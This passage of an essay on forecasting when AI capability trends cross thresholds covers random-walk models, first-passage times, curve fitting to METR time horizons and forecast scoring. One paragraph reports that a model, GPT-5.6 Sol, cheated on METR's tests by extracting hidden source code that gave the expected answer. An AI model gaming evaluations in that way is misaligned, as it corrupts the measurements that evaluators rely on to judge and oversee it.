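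Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the errors, so the good match is partly built in. Averaging the values of θ estimated from the individual series gave only 0.25, which a test of the error distribution rejected. The larger value may compensate for something else, such as trends that changed or technologies with different values of θ. The average also leaves out eight technologies whose estimates were at the limits of 1 or −1, which Farmer and Lafond treat as a sign of a problem with the model or the estimate. Five of the eight were at −1, the value for a fixed trend. In such short series this could be an accident of estimation, but it is weak evidence that not every technology follows a random walk.

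Restricting the test to technologies with significant progress over the whole record also makes the method look more accurate, because a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies would keep improving. Even in this selected group, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast many years ahead, though the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

Using more history improved the forecasts. As m rose from 4 to 16, errors fell about as much as they should if each technology's drift and noise stayed constant. This is a reason to be careful about fitting an AI trend only to the last year or two, but not a decisive one, because few of the series were long enough to test larger values of m, and an AI trend may have changed more than the trends in these series did.

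For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10 and a shock spread of 0.15. They estimated a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level. Extending the straight line would have predicted a fall of more than 80%, without giving the chance that the price wouldn't fall at all.

### Faster technologies are also noisier

Across the 53 technologies, the shock spread grew with the rate of improvement. A straight-line fit gave

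κ = 0.02 + 0.76·|b|,

with an R² of 0.87. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relation. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster progress may amplify fluctuations.

This matters because the uncertainty in a crossing date is approximately

(κ/|b|)·√(τ + τ²/m).

If κ stayed the same, doubling the slope would halve κ/|b|. But if κ rises almost in proportion to the slope, the ratio hardly changes, and a steep trend gives no more precise a date than a shallow one the same number of years ahead. It still reaches a given target sooner, which reduces τ. Using the paper's estimates and all the available history, the dates for a halving in cost are roughly:

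| Technology | Yearly log fall in cost | Shock spread κ | Years to halve | Standard error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 6.9 | 4.3 |

DNA sequencing improved faster than transistors, but its date is less certain because its costs were so much noisier.

The running example has an unusually small κ for its slope of 1.386 a year. At that slope, the straight-line fit predicts a κ of 1.07 and an uncertainty of 1.6 years in the date, about twice the 0.77 years calculated above. A power-law fit to the same technologies predicts a κ of 0.64 and an uncertainty of 1.0 years. No technology in the data improved as fast as the running example, so neither fit's predictions are reliable. Still, they suggest that a forecaster with only a few observations of a very fast trend should be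 suspicious of a small estimate of κ.

### The same test for Wright's law

Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production instead of time. To test it in the same way, Lafond and colleagues rewrote it in yearly changes:

change in ln cost = ω·(change in ln cumulative production) + shock.

If X is the yearly log growth of cumulative production, the error variance becomes

κ_w²·[τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²)],

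where κ_w is the spread of the shocks that remain after accounting for production. When production grows at the same constant rate in the past and the future, the second term is τ²/m and the formula is the one for a time trend. If future growth is twice the past rate, that term quadruples, because the forecast extends further beyond the production data. With κ_w = 0.5, τ = 3 and m = 6, the log error rises from 1.06 to 1.5.

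Lafond and colleagues made hindcasts for 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out one with no production data and another with no growth in production. Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend, even though it was given the true future production figures. When one method forecast too low a cost, the other usually did too.

The results were similar because cumulative production grows very smoothly. Adding up yearly output averages out most of its fluctuations. If output grows at a log rate of 0.1 a year, then by their approximation the growth of cumulative production fluctuates only about 22% as much as the growth of output. The forecaster could estimate ω more precisely if the growth of cumulative production varied more. The same should hold for a law in training compute, because years of steady growth in compute are little help in predicting what would happen if that growth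 slowed.

For solar modules, the shock spread was 0.145 with Wright's law and 0.153 with the time trend, so knowing production narrowed the range by only about 5%.

### When a random walk first reaches the threshold

The error formula describes the level on a chosen date. A forecaster who wants the date itself needs the first-passage time, the first moment at which the walk reaches the threshold. If the walk moves continuously, with a known drift b, and starts a log distance D below the threshold, the first-passage time has the density

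f(t) = D / (κ·√(2π·t³)) · exp(−(D − b·t)² / (2κ²·t)).

Statisticians call this the inverse Gaussian distribution. Schrödinger published it in 1915, and Tweedie named it in 1956, according to *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017). "Inverse" refers to exchanging the roles of position and time: the normal distribution describes where the walk is at a fixed time, and the inverse Gaussian describes when it first reaches a fixed position. Its mean and variance are

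mean = D/b and variance = D·κ²/b³.

In the running example, the mean is 4.159/1.386 = 3.0 years and the standard deviation is 0.62 years. The standard deviation matches the error formula with unlimited history because both treat the drift as known. The distribution has a longer tail on the late side, so its median, 2.94 years, is slightly earlier than its mean.

The median is also earlier than the date on which the walk has an even chance of being above the threshold, which is 3.0 years. A walk can cross and then fall back. On any date, the paths that have crossed include all those now above the threshold and some that are now below it. The chance of having crossed by time t is

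Φ((b·t − D)/(κ·√t)) + exp(2·b·D/κ²)·Φ(−(b·t + D)/(κ·√t)).

The first term is the chance of being above the threshold at time t, and the second is the chance of having crossed and fallen back.

| Years from today | Chance of being above the threshold | Chance of having crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 2.5 | 19% | 22% |
| 3.0 | 50% | 54% |
| 4.0 | 92% | 93% |

The second term is easiest to understand for a walk with no drift. Once such a walk has reached the threshold, it is equally likely to be above or below it at any later time, so the chance of having crossed is twice the chance of being above. This is the reflection principle, and *Inverse Gaussian Distribution, Introduction and Applications* (2025) uses it to derive the density. A strong upward drift makes the walk unlikely to fall back below the threshold, which is why the two columns are so close.

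The chance that a cost is below a threshold on a given date and the chance that it has crossed the threshold by then differ more when progress is slow and noisy. Lafond and colleagues estimate that the log cost of solar modules has an annual drift of −0.121 and shocks with a standard deviation of 0.153. With these values, the mean time for the cost to first halve is 5.7 years and the median is 5.0 years. After 5.7 years, the chance that the cost is below half its starting level is 50%, but the chance that it has been below half at some point is 60%.

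The relevant probability depends on the decision. For a rule that applies permanently after the first crossing, it is the chance that the threshold has already been crossed. For a buyer who will place an order on a fixed date, it is the chance that the price is low enough on that date. Farmer and Lafond calculate the second kind when they compare solar modules with a hypothetical technology that costs a third as much and has no trend. After about 11 years, solar has an even chance of being cheaper, however noisy the competitor's cost is. More noise in that cost spreads the other probabilities over a longer period. The chance that solar has been cheaper at least once by a given date is higher than the chance that it is cheaper on that date.

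A record, such as the largest training run to date, can't fall, so the two chances are the same for it. A random walk only approximates a record because it can fall. In the running example, the walk has about a 0.3% chance of ending a year lower than it started, so the approximation introduces little error.

With independent errors and one release a month, the first crossing had an even chance of occurring at least three months before the median trend's crossing. With a random walk, that lead is only about three weeks, because successive values stay close together and each adds less chance of an early crossing than a new independent error would. If the trend wanders and individual models also scatter around it, the forecaster has to simulate the date of the first crossing.

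With a known positive drift, the walk is certain to cross the threshold eventually, as *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026) notes for particles drifting towards a receiver. If the drift is negative, the probability of ever crossing is exp(−2·|b|·D/κ²). For a drift of −0.1 in the running example, that is 3.6%, whereas a fixed line with the same slope would never cross.

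### Errors shared by every model

A lasting shock affects every value after it occurs, while an error in the measuring method can affect every value in the data. METR's time horizons contain such an error, because an easy set of tasks raises all of them. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any particular model's horizon.

Write the shared error as c:

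ln y_i = a + c + b·t_i + e_i.

Fitting a line recovers only the sum a + c. The slope and the residuals are the same whatever c is, so you can't detect c by plotting the residuals or by testing more models on the same tasks. If c is positive, the measured values are too high and the true crossing comes c/b years later than forecast.

If all the horizons are ten times too long or too short, the forecast date shifts by the time needed for log₂10 = 3.3 doublings, which is 1.9 years at 207 days each. Kwa and colleagues also estimate a shift of around two years in their announcement of the results, and argue from this that the forecast is fairly robust even to large measurement errors. At the one to four doublings a year they consider plausible, the shift ranges from 3.3 years down to ten months.

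Shared errors can make a date more certain than independent errors of the same total size. Take five yearly observations on the running example's trend, each with an error of 0.5, and suppose that 80% of the variance comes from an error that all five share:

| Standard error | All errors independent | 80% of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the line at the average date | 0.22 | 0.46 |
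| Slope | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Crossing date, in years | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Crossing date calculated from the residuals | 0.59 | 0.27 |

A shared error makes the level less certain but the slope more certain, and the slope matters more for a threshold three years away. In the last row, the residuals reflect only the independent errors, which make up a fifth of the variance, so a forecaster who relies on them will report an uncertainty of 0.27 years when the true figure is 0.42. Correcting this requires an outside estimate of the shared error, for instance from a different set of tasks.

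Whether the shared error matters depends on the event being forecast. It cancels in a forecast of when a model will score 167 hours on METR's present tasks, because the line and the threshold both contain it, but it remains in a forecast of when a model will be able to do a month of real work. The METR author who described the sixfold growth also thinks people often overstate the precision of the horizon measurements.

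Changing the tasks is a partial check on how stable the slope is. In January 2026, METR introduced a new set of tasks and found the same doubling time over the whole period as with the old set, 196 days, although the new points fitted a straight line slightly less well. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR hadn't tested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and used their old estimates in both trends. These three models are the earliest in the data and have a large influence on the slope.

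A shared error can affect some models more than others. METR (2026) later corrected a mistake in the regularisation of its success curves. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. In the running example, lowering all five observations by 20% would delay the crossing by two months. If the reduction instead grew steadily from zero four years ago to 20% today, it would also flatten the slope and delay the crossing by three and a half months.

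## Checking the curve against other curves and later results

The ranges calculated so far assume a constant underlying growth rate, so the trend is a straight line on a log scale. They allow for errors in the line's slope and level and for scatter or shocks around it, but not for a bend in the trend. If growth is slowing down or speeding up, a narrow 95% interval can miss the crossing by years.

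Suppose that the slope changes by c each year:

ln y = a + b·t + ½·c·t².

In the running example, the slope today is 1.386 and the threshold is 4.159 away in logs:

| Yearly change in slope | Years until the crossing |
|---|---|
| +0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 3.0 |
| −0.2 | 4.4 |
| −0.25 | never |

The trend never reaches the threshold if c is below −b²/(2D), where D is the log distance to the threshold. In this example, that cutoff is −0.23. The example's five observations are compatible with every row of the table.

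A forecaster can check a fitted curve by fitting other curves to the same data, changing the start date of the data, and testing each curve on later results. If several curves predict those results well, the forecaster can combine their predictions and state the weight given to each.

### Four curves for METR's data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's results. Unlike METR, Moss estimated the models' abilities and their trend together, using a model that educational researchers use for exams:

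P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·(θ − δ))).

Here θ is the AI model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time the task takes people, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Ability follows a curve over model release dates, for which Moss tried a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating S-curve.

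All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, and their calibration was nearly identical. They gave these dates for 50% success:

| Curve | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
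| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never crosses | almost never crosses |

The dates from the linear and quadratic curves are ten months apart for the one-month threshold and 31 months apart for the 125-year threshold. The linear curve's interval for the one-month threshold doesn't include the mean date from either of the other two curves.

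Leaving out individual results tests how well a curve fills gaps within the data, which all four curves can do. It provides little evidence about which curve will predict the results of models released a year later. To test that, the forecaster has to hold out the latest models as a group.

The power law allowed growth to speed up or slow down, and its estimated exponent ruled out a slowdown. But the saturating curve, which slows down, fitted about as well, so the evidence against a slowdown depends on which family of curves is used. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

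The linear model's doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). Its one-month date, February 2029, looks late for such fast growth, probably because Moss used a calendar month of about 730 hours instead of METR's 167 working hours. Moss's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty. At 4.3 months per doubling, it would reach 167 hours in March 2028 and 730 hours around the end of that year. If Moss did use a calendar month, METR's definition would make the linear model's dates about nine months earlier.

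### The dispute over 80% success

An 80% horizon can mean two things when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss's "typical" horizon is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length.

At 80% success, the marginal horizon, which averages over easier and harder tasks of the same length, is shorter than the horizon for a task of average difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing the average task of some length, a 95% chance on an easier one and a 45% chance on one that is harder by the same amount. Its average on the easier and harder tasks is only 70%, so the tasks would have to be shorter for it to average 80%. At 50% success, the gain on easier tasks equals the loss on harder ones, so the two horizons are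 the same.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, and Moss concluded that METR was measuring something close to the typical horizon.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that its method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits each success curve to all the tasks of a given length, so differences in their difficulty already flatten the curve. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong, but was unsure that METR's figure matched either definition.

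Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal horizon was the right target, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the recorded task lengths as differences in difficulty. Moss's data mixed tasks that people had completed with tasks whose lengths were only estimated, and Barry had heard that only 60% of such estimates came within a factor of three of the measured time.

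For Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's marginal horizon was 5 minutes and METR's was 42. Doubling METR's figure, as Barry's results suggest, gives a horizon about 17 times Moss's. At 4.3 months per doubling, that difference shifts the date of any 80% threshold by almost a year and a half. Barry's objection seems sound, but Moss is probably also right that the public data contain too little information on human times to settle the question.

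The choice of definition can also move forecasts by more than the one year given in Moss's summary. Changing the definition delays the post's one-month dates by 11 months for the quadratic, 14 for the power law and 20 for the straight line.

### Combining the curves

When several curves remain plausible, the forecaster can give each a weight w and average their probabilities:

P(crossed by t) = Σ w_k · P(crossed by t, if curve k is right).

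For illustration, give Moss's linear curve a weight of 40%, the quadratic and the power law 25% each, and the saturating curve 10%. Treating each interval as roughly normal gives:

| Curve | Weight | Crossed by end of 2027 | Crossed by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40% | 1% | 84% |
| Quadratic | 25% | 62% | over 99% |
| Power law | 25% | 46% | 99% |
| Saturating | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Combined | | 27% | 83% |

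The straight line alone gives a 1% chance of a crossing by the end of 2027, while the combined forecast gives 27%. The combined 95% range also has no upper limit, because the saturating curve leaves a 10% chance that the crossing never happens.

The weights are partly a matter of judgement. They should reflect how well each curve predicted later data, where such data exist, and can also reflect reasons to expect a bend, such as limits on compute. Stating the weights lets readers substitute their own.

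### A sigmoid that levelled off too early

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed in February that METR's data might already show a slowdown. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025:

h = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁·d + δ₂))).

The fitted curve of horizon against release date is steepest at half its ceiling, which it reaches on 6 June 2025. Horizons were then a little under two hours, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours.

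The sigmoid, like the hyperbola fitted to METR's data, minimises squared errors in the raw horizons. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's log fit, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

Later models soon exceeded the implied ceiling. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, and even the noise-corrected estimates are above five hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also notes that the first model released after the analysis was far from the predicted curve. The single sigmoid therefore failed as a forecast, although Ge and colleagues had presented it as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous prediction.

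Their more elaborate model has held up better, mainly because it is harder to test. It treats a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training models to do in 2024. Each factor follows its own sigmoid. The base ability curve was steepest in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to be steepest in June 2026.

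The two-part model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Measurements from early 2026 can't distinguish the two projections, and the latest measurements were above both. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. In that case, a plateau depends on whether another breakthrough arrives, a question they leave to experts in the field.

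Astral Codex Ten gives two older examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would bend. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off, but the rates kept falling, and successive solar forecasts predicted that yearly installations would stop growing. The examples show that knowing a trend will eventually reach a limit doesn't help much in predicting when, but because they were selected, they can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

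For a trend that nobody understands, the essay suggests Lindy's law, by which a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted A years, the chance that it changes within the next x years is

x / (A + x).

Dating the AI trend from 2019 makes it seven years old (A = 7) and gives a 22% chance of a change within two years. But if growth sped up in 2024, the present trend is about two years old, and the chance is 50%. The rule can't be used to choose between those starting dates or to predict whether growth will slow or accelerate.

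### The case for acceleration

The evidence for faster recent growth is stronger than the evidence for a plateau. In its January 2026 update, METR found a doubling time of 131 days using models released since 2023 and 89 days using those released since 2024, compared with 196 days for the full series. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* summarises recent growth as about tenfold a year (a doubling time of 110 days), up from about threefold a year before 2024.

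Data from other tests also show an acceleration. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They used a program to find the date at which to split the trend in leading models, which was April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast.

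That figure was just short of the factor of two they had set for detecting an acceleration. When they ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. The benchmark result alone is therefore weak evidence, but it dates the change to about the same time as METR's data.

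If growth accelerated only once, in 2024, the forecaster can extend the new, steeper line. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that even this line will flatten in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If growth keeps accelerating, any straight line will give too late a date for crossing the threshold.

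The usual argument for continued acceleration is that an AI able to do everything people can do could handle tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and an ordinary exponential never becomes infinite. Kwa, writing for METR, calls this a good argument but warns that there is little data on how strongly growth will accelerate. He says that changing the parameter for this acceleration in the AI Futures timelines model can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder" between 2028 and 2050.

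A simple calculation shows how one parameter can have so large an effect. Suppose that the next doubling takes six months and each one after it takes f times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

0.5·(1 − f^n)/(1 − f) years,

or 0.5·n years if f = 1.

| Change in each successive doubling time | Six doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter (f = 0.9) | 2.3 years | 4.4 years |
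| No change (f = 1) | 3.0 years | 10 years |
| 10% longer (f = 1.1) | 3.9 years | 28.6 years |

The dates differ by about a year and a half for six doublings and by 24 years for twenty. With f = 0.9, infinitely many doublings would take only five years, so a forecaster who assumes continued acceleration also assumes a date by which every threshold will be crossed.

Measurement problems could also explain some of the apparent acceleration. METR estimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks without timing people on them, and Kwa reports a colleague's concern that systematic errors in these estimates could distort the growth measured in 2025. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on the model's horizon.

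### Training loss at larger scales

Scaling laws for training loss have the same problem. Developers usually fit them to a ladder of small models, with a formula such as

L = E + A₁·N^(−α₁) + A₂·D^(−α₂),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and E is the floor. There is no direct formula for the best values, so a program starts from many guesses, improves each one and keeps the best result.

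On four real ladders, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found other values that match the data at least as well as the ones this procedure returns but extrapolate very differently. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, estimates of the compute needed for a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. If compute grows fivefold a year, the crossing dates differ by 1.6 to 3.1 years.

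Part of the range comes from incomplete searching, since the standard procedure's fits had fitting errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But a better search doesn't always solve the problem. On an artificial ladder, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute, or 2.7 years at the same growth rate.

To find the full range, Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the possible parameter values into boxes. For each box, a program calculates a lower limit on the fitting error. It discards boxes that can't contain a good enough fit and splits the others into smaller boxes, then searches the remaining boxes for the highest and lowest predictions at the target scale. With a three-parameter law, finding each end of the range took less than a minute. The method was too demanding for five-parameter laws at the required precision, so Mlodozeniec and Frei used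 an ordinary search for the real ladders. The true ranges for those ladders can only be wider than the ones it found.

These ranges have no stated probability. A curve can fit somewhat worse than the best one and still be plausible, but how much worse depends on the noise in each training run, and the ladders contain only one run at each setting. To turn a range into a prediction interval, the forecaster needs repeated runs or an assumption about the noise.

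Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, assign probabilities to different curves in advance. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves, including smooth curves, curves with several breaks, and curves that rise before falling again. They then trained a neural network to predict the rest of each curve from its beginning. Given the beginning of a real curve, the network outputs a probability distribution over the rest.

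The method was tested on the later parts of real curves, with the typical error measured on a log scale. For 72 image-classification curves, the error averaged 0.028, compared with 0.041 for the best conventional curve and 0.082 for a power law with a floor. The advantage was smaller on language tasks, 0.019 against 0.022. On machine translation, where the curves are simple, a less flexible Bayesian model did better.

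Even this method leaves out most future breaks. When the visible part of an artificial training curve ended on a downward stretch, Lee and colleagues did not allow a new break after it. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after an unforeseen break, so allowing for one would make the predictions too vague. The method's ranges for a steadily falling curve therefore assume that no new break is coming. In one test, the error rate fell throughout the visible part of the curve and then rose, and the method missed the rise.

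### Forecasts from past dates

A hindcast can show whether a method would have stayed accurate through past bends in the trend. Hindcasting from several past dates is better than using one, because a single date can be unusually easy or hard to forecast from.

Ho and colleagues deliberately chose a hard test, extending the trend in leading models from the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The extended trend slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. Even a small error on their scale can matter, because a difference of 0.2 units is only about four months of progress at the long-run rate but doubles the corresponding time horizon.

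Their long-run rate of capability growth is 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They convert capability C into a METR time horizon in minutes with the formula exp(3.69·C − 4.58), which accounts for 85% of the variation in log horizon. A one-month horizon of 167 hours corresponds to a capability of 3.74. Starting from GPT-5's score of 2.65 in August 2025, the trend reaches that level in about August 2027. Using the ends of the interval for the slope moves the date to March 2027 or January 2028. This isn't an independent check on METR's trend, because the conversion uses METR's horizons.

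METR's own 207-day trend has now had a harder test. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has a horizon of 121 minutes on METR's newer set of tasks. Extending that figure at 207 days per doubling gives the predictions below:

| Model | Date | Predicted horizon | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.9 hours | about 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 4.5 hours | about 6 hours |
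| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 5.4 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluated) | 6.5 hours | at least 16 hours |

The comparison favours the old trend because it starts from o3, which was already above the long-run line. The predictions were accurate for a few months, then fell increasingly far behind the actual results.

Claude Opus 4.6 alone would not be enough to reject the 207-day trend. Its estimate is 0.80 log units above the prediction. The measurement errors are about 0.25 for o3 and 0.66 for Opus 4.6, and real differences between models might add 0.4 for each. If all these errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.90, which is larger than the gap itself. The growing gap across several models is better evidence of a steeper trend, though their errors may be correlated because METR tested them on largely the same tasks.

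Changes in METR's methods explain only a small part of the difference. The 2025 paper estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes, which would lower the prediction for Opus 4.6 from 5.4 to 4.9 hours. METR's later correction to its success curves changed recent horizons by at most 20%. Its correction for noisy task lengths has a larger effect, reducing Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7.6 hours. The horizon would then have doubled every 154 days since o3, compared with every 115 days if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours.

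### Revised dates for a one-month horizon

From 12 hours, a one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings away. The predicted date depends on both the doubling time and the estimate for Opus 4.6:

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (low end of the interval) | May 2027 | November 2027 | December 2028 |
| 7.6 hours (corrected for noise) | March 2027 | September 2027 | August 2028 |
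| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | January 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 66 hours (high end of the interval) | June 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |

For METR's central estimate, the choice of doubling time moves the forecast date by 15 months. The 89-day rate is based on the fewest models and is the most sensitive to errors in the newest ones. Recent results exceed what the 207-day rate predicts. A rate near 131 days, which Moss's linear model also gives, seems the most reasonable middle case. After correcting for noise, it gives a date in the second half of 2027.

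Newer measurements haven't narrowed the range much. METR warns that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used to measure them. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A model with a 12-hour horizon is less than half a doubling below the 16-hour limit, so even at 207 days per doubling, the trend would pass that limit within three months.

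In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts. The higher figure exceeds one month, and the lower one is 3.9 doublings short of it. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of the model's ability.

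In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also includes more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but models were weaker at work requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The date forecast for crossing a one-month threshold on work that a program can check may therefore be too early for work that needs judgement.

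### Scoring a forecast of a date

A forecaster has to specify what will count as the crossing before the results are in, as the case of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. For a time horizon, this includes the set of tasks, the success rate, how cheating is treated, and whether the central estimate or the lower end of its interval must exceed the threshold.

The simplest score, the Brier score, applies to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the crossing will happen by the end of 2027. For a forecast probability p, the score is (p − 1)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, and lower is better. The combined forecast above gives 27%, so it would score 0.53 or 0.07. The straight line gives 1%, so it would score 0.98 or 0.0001.

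A score for the whole distribution uses more of the forecast. Let F(t) be the forecast probability of a crossing by time t, and f(t) its density. The logarithmic score is

- −ln f(t) if the crossing happens at time t,
- −ln[F(t₂) − F(t₁)] if it happens at an unknown time between t₁ and t₂,
- −ln[1 − F(s)] if it hasn't happened by the scoring date s.

The middle case is common because developers release models at intervals and METR doesn't measure all of them. In the last case, the forecaster can score a forecast for a threshold that no model has crossed yet.

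Take two forecasts for the running example, both normal and centred on 3.0 years, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.0 years:

| Outcome | Score with SD 0.5 | Score with SD 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing after 3.2 years | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| No crossing after 3.5 years | 1.84 | 1.18 |
| No crossing after 5 years | 10.4 | 3.8 |

The narrow forecast scores better if the crossing comes close to the predicted date, but much worse if the threshold is still uncrossed long afterwards. Scores are comparable only within a row, because a density, unlike a probability, depends on the unit of time.

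Some people find the logarithmic score too harsh on forecasts that give an outcome almost no chance. The continuous ranked probability score is gentler. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline:

∫ (F(t) − I(t))² dt,

where I(t) is 0 before the crossing and 1 afterwards. If no crossing has happened, the forecaster stops the integral at the scoring date.

Leaving out uncrossed thresholds would bias the comparison. Suppose one forecaster expects ten thresholds to be crossed within two years and another expects them to take five years. If three have been crossed after two years and the scorer counts only those, the first forecaster looks accurate despite being wrong about the other seven.

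When a threshold is distant, the date score barely distinguishes between forecasts in the early years. Forecasts centred on 2029 and 2035 both gave a crossing by 2026 very little chance, so both score close to zero while the threshold remains uncrossed. The forecaster can learn sooner by also scoring predictions of the level before the crossing. For example, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours when the old trend predicted 5.4, which put it 1.15 doublings ahead, or about eight months at 207 days per doubling.

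Forecasts for several thresholds on the same trend are not independent tests. If growth speeds up, a model may cross the one-day, one-week and one-month thresholds earlier than forecast, all for the same reason. Whether a forecaster gets all three dates right or all three wrong, the result is mainly one test of their estimate of the slope.
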